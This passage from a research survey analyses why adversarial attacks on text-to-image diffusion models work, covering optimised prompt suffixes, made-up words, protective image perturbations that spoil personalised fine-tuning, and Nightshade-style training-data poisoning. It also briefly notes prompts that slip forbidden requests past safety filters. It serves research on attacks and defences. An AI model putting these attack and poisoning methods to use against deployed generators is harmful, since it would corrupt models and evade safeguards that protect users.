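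The damage increased when the pixel-space model processed the pictures more times, with FID rising from 54 to 78. That could mean the denoiser magnifies the perturbation a little on each pass. But the comparison didn't include clean photographs processed the same number of times, so repeated processing alone might explain part of the rise.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would attack a pixel-space model in several ways under one per-pixel budget, such as 16/255, and measure $A$ for edits at several strengths. The attacks should include raising the noise-prediction error, disturbing the middle of the network and changing the finished picture directly. Random perturbations of the same size would show how much the edits change without any attack. A model like DeepFloyd's second stage would also need a guide image made from the perturbed picture.

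Researchers would run each attack with the noise known in advance and again with fresh noise, averaging over more and more draws until the damage stopped increasing. The combination of results would point to a cause:

| Noise known in advance | Fresh noise, strongest attack | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Attack fails | The denoiser is stable |
| Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Randomness protects it |
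| Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Earlier attacks were too weak |

Even the first outcome would depend on the attacks tried, since a stronger attack might exist. The result would be more convincing if the same attacks quickly broke a model known to be fragile.

The comparison with latent models needs a control too, because the models that Xue and Chen compared also differed in size, training data and resolution. Researchers could put Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder in front of a pixel-space model, to compress and restore every photograph before it reaches the denoiser. They would then attack this combination and the same denoiser alone, using the same budget. If the combination broke easily and the denoiser alone did not, the difference could only come from the autoencoder.

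## Prompt attacks: the text encoder and the model's learned associations

Attacks on prompts bypass the image encoder. Researchers have attributed their success to the text encoder, which may not be sensitive enough to word order, and to the associations between words and pictures that the whole model has learned. The evidence favours learned associations, but many successful attacks contain an ordinary word for the thing the attacker wants to see, so it is not surprising that the model draws it. It is harder to explain why the model leaves out what the prompt asked for first.

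### Swapping one object for another

Shahgir and colleagues made the most detailed study of why these attacks work. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one noun, such as "a fish swimming in an aquarium" and "a turtle swimming in an aquarium". For each pair, they searched ten times for a five-token suffix that, when added to the first prompt, would make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw the second scene. They generated five pictures with each suffix, and 26.4 per cent of the 1,000 attacks succeeded.

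The search compares texts and never examines a picture. Let $H(x)$ be the long list of numbers that results from joining the text encoder's vectors for all 77 positions in a prompt, including the empty ones. If $s$ is the original prompt and $t$ the target, the search looks for a prompt $x$ that maximises

$$S(x)=\cos\big(H(t),H(x)\big)-\cos\big(H(s),H(x)\big)$$

A cosine similarity of 1 is a perfect match, so a good suffix raises the prompt's similarity to the target text and lowers its similarity to the original.

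Before the search adds anything, $x$ equals $s$ and the score is $\cos(H(t),H(s))-1$. This is the same number whether the attacker wants to turn a fish into a turtle or a turtle into a fish. If the distance between the two prompts decided the outcome, both directions would be equally hard, but often they weren't:

| Change | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Fish to turtle, in an aquarium | 90% | 0% |
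| Horse to swan, on a lake | 90% | 0% |
| Cabin to backpack, on a mountain | 90% | 20% |
| Dog to light bulb, drawn on a blackboard | 80% | 0% |
| Man to woman, reading in a library | 70% | 50% |
| Dragon to knight, with a treasure chest | 0% | 0% |

### What predicts success

Shahgir and colleagues first suspected that unusual prompts would be easier to attack. They measured how unusual a prompt was by its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the sentence poorly. The difference in perplexity between the target and original prompts had almost no correlation with attack success ($r=0.05$).

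Their second candidate was how easily the model draws the target when asked for it directly. They generated 64 pictures for each target prompt and counted those that matched. The number of matches correlated weakly with attack success ($r=0.28$).

The third candidate did best. They replaced the noun with an empty token, as in "a ___ swimming in an aquarium", to find out which objects the model favours when the prompt doesn't name one. If $b$ is this blank prompt, the measure is

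$$\Delta_2=d(t,b)-d(s,b),\qquad d(u,v)=1-\cos\big(H(u),H(v)\big)$$

$\Delta_2$ is negative when the target is closer to the blank prompt than the original is. It correlated moderately with attack success ($r=-0.39$). Attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time when $\Delta_2$ was negative and 12 per cent when it was positive.

The formula above differs from the one printed in the paper, which uses the same cosine symbol as the search score, where it means similarity. If it meant similarity here too, a negative value would put the target further from the blank prompt, and the results would contradict the paper's explanation. Reading the symbol as cosine distance removes the contradiction. The aquarium pair confirms this reading. Its value is +0.05 for the change from turtle to fish, and Shahgir and colleagues report that the model strongly favours turtles, so the fish must be further from the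 blank prompt.

They then combined the two useful predictors, counting a target as easy if at least 90 per cent of its plain pictures matched. They also tested 1,000 pairs that a program had made from photo captions, and repeated the first experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives average success, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Target | Hand-made pairs, version 2.1 | Automatic pairs, version 2.1 | Hand-made pairs, version 1.4 |
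|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and closer to the blank prompt | 60% (27) | 35% (239) | 55% (19) |
| Easy, but further away | 17% (31) | 21% (226) | 25% (24) |
| Hard, but closer | 17% (23) | 13% (260) | 12% (31) |
| Hard, and further away | 5% (19) | 9% (274) | 6% (26) |

The pattern held in both versions, which have different text encoders, so it isn't specific to one encoder. The gap was much smaller for the automatic pairs, at 35 versus 9 per cent instead of 60 versus 5. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to poor pairs that their checks missed, such as "herd of zebras" and "images of zebras". But they built the larger set to guard against a lucky choice of examples, so it gives a better estimate of the size of the effect.

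### How far the predictors explain the attacks

The groups of hand-made pairs are small, and the pairs are probably not all independent. Reversing a pair reverses the sign of $\Delta_2$, and exactly 50 of the 100 pairs have a negative value, so the set probably consists of 50 scenes that the researchers tested in both directions. Even if all 100 were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.54 to −0.21 for the correlation with $\Delta_2$, and from 0.09 to 0.45 for ease of drawing. Taken separately, $\Delta_2$ accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in success and ease of drawing for about 8 per cent, but the data can't show which matters more.

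How easily the generator can draw a scene also predicts, rather unsurprisingly, whether an attack will succeed. If a plain request for a dragon guarding treasure often fails, a suffix meant to produce that scene will probably fail too. This reflects the generator's limits and does little to explain why attacks work.

The blank-prompt measure is more interesting, but it shows only which noun is closer to the blank prompt in the text encoder, not what the model draws. A third factor could produce the correlation. For instance, nouns that are common in captions might lie closer to the blank prompt and also have a stronger effect on the denoiser.

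To separate these possibilities, researchers could fine-tune only the denoiser on pictures of fish in aquariums until it stopped favouring turtles, then repeat the attacks. The text vectors, and so $\Delta_2$, would stay the same. If turning turtles into fish became easy, the denoiser's bias towards turtles would be a cause of the asymmetry. If nothing changed, the text encoder would be the more likely cause.

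### Ordinary words in the suffixes

Many of the suffixes contain the target's name or a related word. The one that turned a human into a robot contained "robot", and the one that turned a fish into a turtle contained "tortoise". In six of the one-sided examples that Shahgir and colleagues list, every suffix includes the target's name, part of it or a closely related word. When they blocked the word "castle", the search found "palace" or "fort", or assembled "castle" from smaller pieces, and the attacks were no less successful. Two tokens, one of them "porsche", were enough to turn a red panda in a forest into a car.

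A prompt that mentions a fish and then a tortoise calls for both animals, so a model that draws only a turtle has wrongly omitted the fish. Researchers already knew that Stable Diffusion sometimes drops one of several objects from an ordinary prompt. Some of these "attacks" may therefore do little more than find prompts that trigger this known fault.

This would also explain the one-sided results, which neither geometry nor superposition could easily do. Suppose that the model draws only one of two nouns and that their order matters little. "Human" followed by "robot" is then nearly equivalent to "robot" followed by "human", and the model draws the same noun in both cases. If that noun is the robot, the attack from human to robot succeeds and the reverse attack fails. A strict version of this explanation can't be right, because it implies that the success rates in the two directions add up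 to no more than 100 per cent, and those for the man and the woman add up to 120. But a suffix has five tokens, so it can add weight to the target in more than one way.

One control would be to add only the target word to the original prompt. If that worked nearly as often as an optimised suffix, the optimisation would explain little of the attack's success. A much lower success rate would mean that the other tokens help to suppress the original noun.

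Shahgir and colleagues restricted their search for adversarial suffixes to tokens for single keyboard characters, which carry almost no meaning. The resulting suffixes could remove a young man from a picture of a snake and a young man, but couldn't turn the flower under a bee into a leaf. Disturbing the prompt seems to be enough to erase an object, but replacing it with a chosen one usually takes a meaningful word.

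The words that an attack removes may also matter. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) compared attacks that could replace different parts of speech. The average score for producing the target was 0.024 when the attack replaced prepositions, 0.040 for adjectives and adverbs, and 0.068 for verbs, against 0.001 for the baseline. A verb usually contributes more to a scene than a preposition does, though all these scores are low.

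### Does the text encoder ignore word order?

The idea that word order matters little has independent support. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP could match a picture with "the horse is eating the grass" rather than "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right on 59 per cent of thousands of such choices, and on 62 per cent when the captions swapped adjectives instead, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It came close to behaving like a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order.

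CLIP was still somewhat sensitive to word order. Given a caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the right one 46 per cent of the time on one dataset and 59.5 per cent on another, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Scrambling every caption in the first dataset reduced the share of pictures for which CLIP ranked a matching caption first, from 50 to 34 per cent. That is a drop of about a third, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe most models' losses in this test as marginal.

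They suggest that the cause is CLIP's training task, which is to match each picture with its caption from a large batch. The other captions in the batch rarely contain the same words in a different order, so CLIP can nearly always pick the right one from the words alone. To test this, they trained CLIP further with reordered captions as wrong answers, along with very similar pictures. Its score on the word-order test rose from 46 to 86 per cent, while ordinary further training lowered it to 36 per cent. This is good evidence about the cause, because changing the training largely removed the weakness.

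It is less clear how much CLIP's weak sensitivity to word order contributes to prompt attacks. Shahgir and colleagues reasoned that if CLIP hardly registers order, a search that changes several tokens at once should do better than one that changes a single token. The multi-token search succeeded in 26.4 per cent of attacks and the single-token search in 24.4 per cent. With 1,000 attacks for each method, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

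Their results for colours also fit the bag-of-words explanation poorly. If the model treated prompts strictly as bags of words, adding "blue" later in a prompt for "a red car" would make it describe a blue car as much as a red one. Yet every attempt to turn a red car blue failed, as did most other attacks on colours. Something in the model seems to keep "red" attached to "car".

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, may have found part of the reason. They trained linear classifiers to recover, from the text vector alone, which colour belonged to which object. On a dataset of coloured shapes, the classifiers were right 100 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 12 per cent. When CLIP had to match captions with pictures of the same shapes, it was right 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50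 per cent. So the text vector contains the information, but CLIP loses it when it compares text with images.

One of their controls weakens the result somewhat, because their classifiers still recovered the right colour 85 per cent of the time from a text encoder trained to register colours without linking them to objects. But a generator doesn't use CLIP's comparison between text and images. Its denoiser takes the text vectors and can learn to use whatever they contain, so a poor score on the matching test doesn't prove that Stable Diffusion lacks information about word order.

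### Nouns that compete

The structure of CLIP's text encoder is another reason to look beyond the encoder for an explanation. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix cannot alter the vector for "fish" earlier in the prompt. In the aquarium example, the denoiser still receives the original vector for "fish" but generates an image without any fish. About 8 of the 77 vectors are unchanged. The suffix changes the rest, including those for the empty positions, which contain some information about the whole prompt.

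*CAHS-Attack* attributes the vulnerability of Stable Diffusion to a fragile text encoder, but this argument suggests that the denoiser also contributes. An experiment by Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, supports this. Changing "peak" to "peafowl" in a prompt about a mountain had made the mountain disappear. To find out whether the words had interfered with each other inside the text encoder, they encoded a prompt about a mountain and a prompt about a peafowl separately, then gave the denoiser both sets of vectors. The image still showed almost nothing of the mountain. Because the text encoder had never processed the two nouns together, the interference in this case must have happened in the denoiser. This is only one example, but the design is good and would be easy to repeat on many pairs.

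Du and colleagues think that the winner is the object that takes shape first. They measured how closely the unfinished picture $x_t$ resembles the final one $x_0$ at each step, and defined the speed of generation as the gain in one step:

$$v(t)=\mathrm{SSIM}(x_t,x_0)-\mathrm{SSIM}(x_{t+1},x_0)$$

The step number $t$ counts down as the picture forms. Across 1,000 pictures of different objects generated from the same starting noise, some objects formed much sooner than others. If a peafowl's outline forms before the mountain's, later steps may have no room left for the mountain. This could also explain the one-sided swaps, since the faster-forming object would appear whichever noun came first. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly the objects in Shahgir and colleagues' pairs form and checking whether those speeds predict success better than $\Delta_2$ does.

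When two objects have similar outlines, the model may merge them instead. The prompt "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. Du and colleagues reproduced this by starting with a prompt for the salmon and switching to one for the feather after the first few steps. Switching to "magician" at the same point produced nothing like a magician. Because they intervened in the process, these results are better evidence than a correlation would be that the rough shape formed early on limits what a later prompt can add.

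They also argue that a word's position matters, but their evidence for this is weaker. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" with "pistol" still produced clogs. But "footwear" names the kind of object to draw, so its meaning could explain the difference as well as its position. A second test, which put a cat, a pistol and clogs in different orders, avoids this problem but includes only a few pictures.

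### Double meanings and pieces of words

Some attacks work by changing which meaning of a word the model draws. Du and colleagues found that adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" changed the image from the animal to a baseball bat. In another case, "a warthog and a traitor" produced a military vehicle. Warthog is also the name of an armoured vehicle, so the model may have learned both uses of the word.

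OpenAI's 2022 generator DALL·E 2 handled ambiguity differently. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) report in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that it sometimes drew both meanings of a noun in one picture and could let one word affect two separate objects. Ambiguity also limited the attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023), which left out synonyms because a rarer synonym often has other meanings, and the model may draw one of those.

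Made-up words are harder to explain because they seem to have no meaning. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked DALL·E 2 for pictures containing writing, then used the gibberish in those pictures as new prompts. The string "Apoploe vesrreaitais" usually gave birds, though sometimes flying insects. Another string gave insects or other pests about half the time. Daras and Dimakis note that reliable strings were hard to find. They proposed that such strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, which would place them close to real words such as "bird". They couldn't check this because they had access only to the finished pictures.

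Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offered a more ordinary explanation. CLIP splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and the first pieces of "Apoploe" and similar strings also occur in the Latin names of bird families, such as Apodidae and Ploceidae. If captions in the training data paired those names with birds, the pieces alone might be enough to make the model draw a bird. He also showed that nonsense words made from parts of the words for "bird" in several European languages produced pictures of birds.

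Shared tokens can't fully explain the effect, since words that Millière cut at other points worked just as well. Looser resemblances also had an effect. Invented words that looked like Latin species names produced images of living things, and an invented Italian-looking place name produced an old Italian town. One made-up word that produced birds in DALL·E 2 produced houses in DALL·E mini, a smaller and unrelated model. Millière points out that both the word and the houses looked French, so DALL·E mini may have responded to the word's general appearance instead of its parts.

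These strings could be non-robust features, since a fragment of a Latin name is in fact associated with pictures of birds. But the evidence consists of examples, without success rates or a comparison with random strings. The examples show that learned fragments can steer a generator, but they don't show how many attacks depend on them.

### Newer text encoders

Yuksekgonul and colleagues guessed that generators would handle relations between objects better if their text encoder were a language model trained only on text, such as T5. Most later systems do use a language model. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine T5 with CLIP, and the smaller version of FLUX.2 uses Qwen3, a large language model.

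T5's output does depend on word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared T5's averaged output for original and scrambled texts. The cosine similarity was 0.906 when blocks of eight words were shuffled and 0.729 when all the words were shuffled individually. The similarity stayed at about 0.90 for the average of T5's input vectors, before the network has related the words to each other.

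Image generators may not use much of this information. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced each token's vector with an average of its vectors from many unrelated sentences. The average keeps the token's meaning but loses everything about the rest of the prompt. This was often enough for simple prompts. For harder ones, they averaged only over sentences with the word in the same position, so the vector also kept the word's place in the prompt. With these vectors, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 made pictures about as good and as faithful to the prompt as with the full vectors, according to a vision-language model that compared them. The prompt "a white box on a black box" also produced a white box on a black one, not the reverse.

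Spingarn and colleagues conclude that the image model itself determines how the words relate. If so, a better text encoder might not stop one noun from displacing another. Researchers could also use their method to test how an adversarial suffix works, by replacing every vector in a successful adversarial prompt with its averaged version. If the attack still succeeded, it would depend on the separate meanings of the words. If it failed, it would depend on how the text encoder combines them, which would support the claim that the encoder is fragile.

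The choice of encoder might still change which attacks work. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding* (2024) found that generators with T5 followed a phrase equally well anywhere in the prompt, whereas those with decoder-only language models, the kind behind chatbots, followed phrases near the end less well. A suffix might therefore have less influence on generators with decoder-only models.

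Replacing CLIP has not made generators immune to prompt attacks. *MMDT* (2025), a set of safety and reliability tests, gave several models prompts selected using attacks on other models. FLUX did best, with 61.6 per cent correct. Most models did badly on prompts that specified where objects should be relative to each other. Generators often get this wrong on ordinary prompts too, so the score reflects both the attacks and the difficulty of the task.

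### Is a prompt attack an adversarial example?

Prompt attacks don't fit the usual definition of an adversarial example, because words can't change imperceptibly. Millière accepts this for made-up words, but calls them adversarial in a broader sense because they look meaningless to people and still produce a specific result. Shahgir and colleagues write that producing "true adversarial attacks" was not a central aim of their work.

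Most studies of prompt attacks compare the picture with the wrong prompt. Suppose an attack changes prompt $p$ into $p'$, and let $A(p)$ be the set of pictures that a careful reader would accept for $p$. Studies usually count the attack as successful when the picture falls outside $A(p)$. But the model received $p'$, so it has made a mistake only if the picture falls outside $A(p')$.

By this standard, the attacks described above differ widely. A baseball bat is a correct response to "a bat and a ball", so that attack exposes no error. A lone turtle is a wrong response to a prompt that mentions both a fish and a tortoise, but the error is an omission. Nobody can say what a correct picture of a made-up word would be. The clearest adversarial examples are the suffixes of stray keyboard characters that erase an object, since a reader would ignore the characters and still expect to see the young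 man. Other attacks try to get forbidden requests past safety filters. These are poor evidence about causes because their success depends on the filter as well as the generator.

Some recent studies choose prompts that avoid this problem. *MetaLogic* (2025) compares the pictures that FLUX.1-dev and DALL·E 3 generate for 800 pairs of logically equivalent prompts, such as two that list the same objects in a different order. If the pictures for a pair are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which trains text encoders to resist attack, limits the attacker to a few changed characters and an approved set of sentences, because a freer attack could change what the prompt means.

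A prompt attack should also do better than random changes. On short prompts of the form "a photo of a salmon", Du and colleagues' attack made the object unrecognisable to an automatic classifier for 91.1 per cent of 1,000 kinds of object, but random words did so for 79.2 per cent. They give no failure rate for the unaltered prompts, so some of these failures might have happened anyway. On long prompts the gap was much wider, with 81.2 per cent for the attack and 41.4 per cent for random changes. But the random changes were milder, leaving the text vectors with a similarity of 0.94 to the original, compared with 0.84 for the attack. Part of the gap may therefore come from the attack changing the prompt more.

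## Why perturbed images spoil fine-tuning

Perturbed photographs probably spoil personalised fine-tuning in two steps. The image encoder turns a faint change in the pixels into a large change in the latents, and training then ties that change to the word meant to represent a person or a style. Researchers disagree about the second step. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that training learns a wrong association. *CAT* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training correctly learns images that the encoder has already distorted. The experiments don't rule out either account, and both could be true.

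### Worse than the photographs

Someone using DreamBooth supplies around four photographs of one person. The captions contain an identifier, a rare string of letters that the model is meant to learn as the person's name. Training also uses pictures of other people, captioned without the identifier, so that the model doesn't forget what people in general look like. If the owner has added a perturbation $\delta$ to her photographs $x$, training minimises

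$$L_{\text{denoiser}}(x+\delta,\;c_V)+\lambda\,L_{\text{denoiser}}(\bar x,\;\bar c)$$

Here $c_V$ is a caption containing the identifier $V$, $\bar x$ and $\bar c$ are images of the other people and their captions, and $\lambda$ sets their weight.

The perturbation is hard to see in the photographs, yet the resulting portraits look much worse than the photographs do. Random noise has no such effect. Liu and colleagues report this without figures, but *PID* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2024) measured it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using four photographs of each of ten celebrities. Portraits from a model trained on the untouched photographs had a likeness score of 0.480. The score was 0.479 with random noise and 0.329 with an optimised perturbation under the same limit.

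The noise was somewhat weaker than the perturbation. Li and colleagues drew it uniformly from the permitted range, so a typical (root-mean-square) change was 58 per cent of the limit, whereas PGD tends to change pixels by the full limit. But noise at that strength had almost no effect, so the difference in strength is unlikely to explain the gap.

### A wrong meaning for the new word

Liu and colleagues explain the damage as shortcut learning, in which a model lowers its training error by relying on a pattern that merely accompanies what it should learn. They set this out as a causal graph. The clean photograph $X$ and the perturbation $\Delta$ together produce the perturbed photograph, $X'=X+\Delta$. Training should link the identifier to the person, but it can also link it to the perturbation:

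$$V\to X\ \ \text{(intended)}\qquad\qquad V\to\Delta\ \ \text{(shortcut)}$$

The graph is only a hypothesis, but it shows where the ambiguity lies. The identifier appears only with the perturbed photographs, which all contain both the face and the pattern, so nothing in them shows which of the two it names. The word "person" already has a meaning, which the pictures of other people reinforce, but the identifier has almost none, so it can come to mean whatever "person" doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues add that training tends to link the identifier to the pattern because fine, noisy detail is easier to learn than a face. A direct test would track how early in training the face and the pattern each appear in the generated portraits.

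Evidence for a mismatch between image and caption comes from CLIP, which embeds images and text in a shared space. Clean photographs, perturbed photographs and descriptions of a person's face were embedded in this space and plotted in three ways. The perturbed photographs had moved away from the region for "person". A CLIP-based classifier choosing between "person" and "noise" was also more likely to label them "noise". Harmless random noise might move a photograph the same way, so the test needs to compare perturbed photographs with ones containing random noise.

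Stable Diffusion doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, so the photographs never pass through it during fine-tuning. A shift in CLIP's joint space can therefore be a symptom of the damage, but not its cause.

A mismatch between image and caption may not be a reliable sign of a perturbed image. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that matches images with captions could detect images perturbed to teach a generator the wrong meaning of an ordinary word. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean images, the model caught 89 per cent of plainly mislabelled images but only 47 per cent of the perturbed ones. Removing the flagged images lowered the attack's success by less than 4 per cent, so the images that passed the check were enough to do the damage. Shan and colleagues suggest that caption-matching models capture the general content of a picture, while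 a generator's image encoder has to preserve fine detail.

### Giving the noise its own word

The strongest evidence for the shortcut account comes from changing the captions. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on perturbed faces, adding a word for the noise to the captions. They captioned pictures of other people as free of the noise, and later prompted the model for portraits without it. If the model had associated the noise with the identifier only because the captions had no better word for it, the new word should allow the identifier to represent the person instead.

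Likeness rose from −0.27 to 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, and picture quality rose from −0.43 to 0.04. In sample pictures, the noise word by itself came to produce much the same pattern as the identifier had produced without it. This is good evidence that a model can separate the face from the pattern, and therefore that the perturbation hasn't erased the face from the latents.

The result with the extra word is weaker evidence that the wrong association was the whole problem. Models trained on untouched photographs scored only −0.13 for likeness in the main comparison, so the extra word apparently produced better likenesses than clean data did, which breaking a shortcut can't explain. Liu and colleagues also steered the generator away from noisy, low-quality pictures when they made the portraits, and this may have improved the likenesses.

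The result also depended heavily on the wording of the noise label. Across four labels, the average of likeness and quality ranged from −0.61 to 0.34. This may be because the label, like the identifier, appears in the caption of every perturbed photograph. The photographs still can't show which word means the face and which means the noise, so the model has to rely on what it already associates with the words. The causal graph doesn't include these prior associations.

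### The wrong picture, learned correctly

Peng and colleagues argue that the damage is complete before fine-tuning begins. They perturbed faces with nine methods, using a budget of 16/255, and passed them through the image encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the same faces and clipped it at the same limit. With every method, the perturbed face's latent was further from the original latent than the noisy face's was, on average across four images from each of two collections. Clipped noise of this kind has a typical size of about 72 per cent of the limit, so the comparison again slightly favours the perturbation.

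This agrees with the earlier finding that the encoder amplifies perturbations, and adds the random control. It doesn't show whether training copes with the distorted latents, so Peng and colleagues tested that separately. A model fine-tuned on a single picture soon memorises it and reproduces it when given the same caption. If the model can learn a distorted latent, it should reproduce that just as well. For a training latent $z$ and the latent $\tilde z$ that the fine-tuned model generates, they measured

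$$s=\frac{\|z-\tilde z\|}{\max(z_c)-\min(z_c)}$$

where $z_c$ is the latent of the clean picture. The printed formula compares every training latent with the output for the clean picture, but that would not test what the model had learned from the others, so it is presumably a slip.

For all nine methods and two kinds of fine-tuning, the error on the perturbed picture was within or near the range set by the errors on the clean and noisy versions. Peng and colleagues conclude that the diffusion process learns distorted latents effectively, and that protection works mainly because of this distortion. They also found that adapters that realign the encoder restore much of the likeness, which supports this conclusion.

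The memorisation test used one photograph, and the width of the band came from one comparison with random noise. The test also doesn't address Liu and colleagues' argument. A model that has tied the identifier entirely to the pattern could still reproduce a memorised picture, including both the pattern and the face, because the caption is linked to the whole picture. The shortcut matters when someone prompts the model for the same person in a new scene, because the output should then carry over only some parts of the training pictures.

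### Moving the mean or the variance

Li and colleagues made perturbations that moved either the mean or the variance of the encoder's output as far as possible from its usual value, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results:

| Training photographs | Likeness | FID | Quality score | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.480 | 145 | 4.3 | 15.4 |
| Random noise | 0.479 | 151 | 4.5 | 12.2 |
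| Mean moved | 0.370 | 243 | −5.4 | 21.7 |
| Variance moved | 0.329 | 265 | −0.9 | 16.4 |

They conclude that moving the mean mostly spoils texture, covering the portraits with heavy noise, while moving the variance stops the model from learning the subject. The figures support the claim about texture, but the difference in likeness is smaller because moving the mean also reduced likeness a good deal.

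The division may come from how training uses the latent. If only the mean has moved, the model receives nearly the same wrong latent each time it trains on a photograph, so it can learn the error as a stable pattern. If the variance is very large, the latent varies widely between draws, and the model has little consistent to learn from. It might then generate a more ordinary-looking face, which would fit the nearly normal BRISQUE score. A model that faithfully learned such noisy latents should produce noisy portraits.

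A further experiment by Li and colleagues complicates this. They built a perturbation that shifted both the mean and the standard deviation, which raised FID to 412. When they then held the standard deviation at zero or near its normal value during fine-tuning, FID fell to between 202 and 208, but likeness stayed at about 0.25, compared with 0.48 for untouched photographs. The shifted mean alone therefore seems able to keep the model from learning the face. However, fixing the standard deviation may itself harm training, as Li and colleagues warn for the value of zero, and the comparison doesn't include untouched photographs trained in the same way.

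### A wrong association or a wrong image?

The disagreement comes down to whether fine-tuning exaggerates the pattern relative to the face. Suppose, as a simplification, that $f$ is what distinguishes this person's latent from the latent $z_{\text{person}}$ of people in general, and $p$ is the pattern that the encoder makes out of the perturbation. A training latent is then $z_{\text{person}}+f+p$, and a typical generated latent is

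$$\tilde z=z_{\text{person}}+a\,f+b\,p$$

If the model learns the wrong image correctly, $a$ and $b$ are both about 1. If it learns the shortcut instead, $b$ is well above $a$, and in the extreme case $a$ is zero.

Liu and colleagues' observation doesn't settle which explanation is right, because they compared the generated portraits with the perturbed photographs, which the model never received directly. A better test would be to decode the training latents back into pictures and compare the portraits with those. If the portraits were about as bad as the decoded pictures, that would support Peng and colleagues, whereas a stronger pattern and a weaker face in the portraits would support the shortcut explanation.

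The accounts also differ on whether the pattern has to be the same in every photograph. If the model faithfully learns the distortion, any large distortion would spoil the portraits. If it learns a wrong meaning for a word, it can do so more easily when the same pattern accompanies the word each time. Park and colleagues' results favour the second account, because a perturbation that shifted the denoiser's error in the same direction for every image lowered likeness far more than one that increased the error more.

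If all the harm lay in the encoding, a perturbation should work equally well whatever caption is used in fine-tuning, because the image encoder doesn't process captions. Li and colleagues found that one of Anti-DreamBooth's methods worked less well when the caption differed from the one used to compute the perturbation, with likeness rising from 0.277 to 0.387. But they reported the best of several models for differing captions, which inflates the score. Their own perturbation, which they computed without any caption, also seemed to weaken, as likeness rose from 0.257 to 0.303. Subtracting that rise from the first leaves perhaps 0.06 for the caption to explain, and even this disappeared when they kept the text encoder fixed during fine-tuning.

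Both accounts can hold for the same photograph. The shortcut needs a pattern strong enough to compete with a face, and the encoder produces one. Even if the model learns the latents faithfully, that doesn't determine which word it attaches the pattern to. The balance between the two accounts may also vary with the kind of perturbation. Among the seven methods that Liu and colleagues compared, Anti-DreamBooth, whose perturbations are designed to account for the fine-tuning, harmed likeness most, and PhotoGuard, whose perturbations target the encoder, harmed it least. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Anti-DreamBooth was among the weakest methods and Mist, which uses the encoder loss, was among the strongest. The teams used different budgets and scores, so their results may not contradict each other, but they are a reason not to expect the same balance for every method.

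### A few bad images among millions

In personalised fine-tuning, the perturbed photographs are the model's only examples of the subject. When someone poisons a large training set, a few misleading images have to counteract the effect of many accurate ones. Shan and colleagues showed that around 100 misleading images, far fewer than had long seemed necessary, could make Stable Diffusion or SDXL draw the wrong object for a common word.

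The Nightshade paper attributes the success of small poisoning attacks to how few training images concern any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, more than 92 per cent of the nouns each appear in the captions of less than 0.04 per cent of the images. An attacker who wants to change what a model draws for "dragon" therefore has to outweigh only the images of dragons and closely related things. In a model trained from scratch on a million images, the number of poisoned images needed for 90 per cent success grew in proportion to the number of related clean images and was about 2 per cent of that number.

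With 2 per cent of the images poisoned, the model draws the wrong object nine times in ten, whereas a model that matched its training data exactly would do so about one time in fifty. Scarcity doesn't explain this difference. Shan and colleagues attribute it to the consistency of the poisoned images. Correctly labelled pictures of dogs differ in pose, setting and caption, so their effects on the weights partly cancel, while the poisoned images all shift the weights in the same direction. Ordinary mislabelled pictures, which vary more, also worked, but it took 500 to 1,000 of them.

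That last result shows that a generator can learn a wrong association from unperturbed images. In Nightshade, the perturbation mainly hides the mismatch between image and caption, by making a picture that looks like a dog affect training like a picture of a cat. With 200 poisoned images, the model failed on words close in meaning to the target 94 per cent of the time and on distant words 5 per cent of the time, so the poisoning seems to change what the model draws for a whole group of related words.

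A few hundred poisoned images were enough to affect the ready-made models, which doesn't fit the simplest explanations. These models had already seen an average of 986,000 images related to each concept, and 2 per cent of that would be nearly 20,000. A few hundred probably sufficed because the models were then training on only 100,000 new images, few of which concerned the target. The number of clean images of the target in the recent training data seems to matter more than the total the model has seen.

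In the other result, Nightshade images that Shan and colleagues made with Stable Diffusion 2 succeeded 86 per cent of the time against DeepFloyd, a pixel-space model. DeepFloyd has no image encoder whose latents the images could distort, so distorted latents can't be the only way in which perturbed images cause a generator to learn something false. Nightshade limits how different a picture looks overall instead of limiting the change to each pixel, which may allow changes that affect many kinds of network.

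### When the whole model collapses

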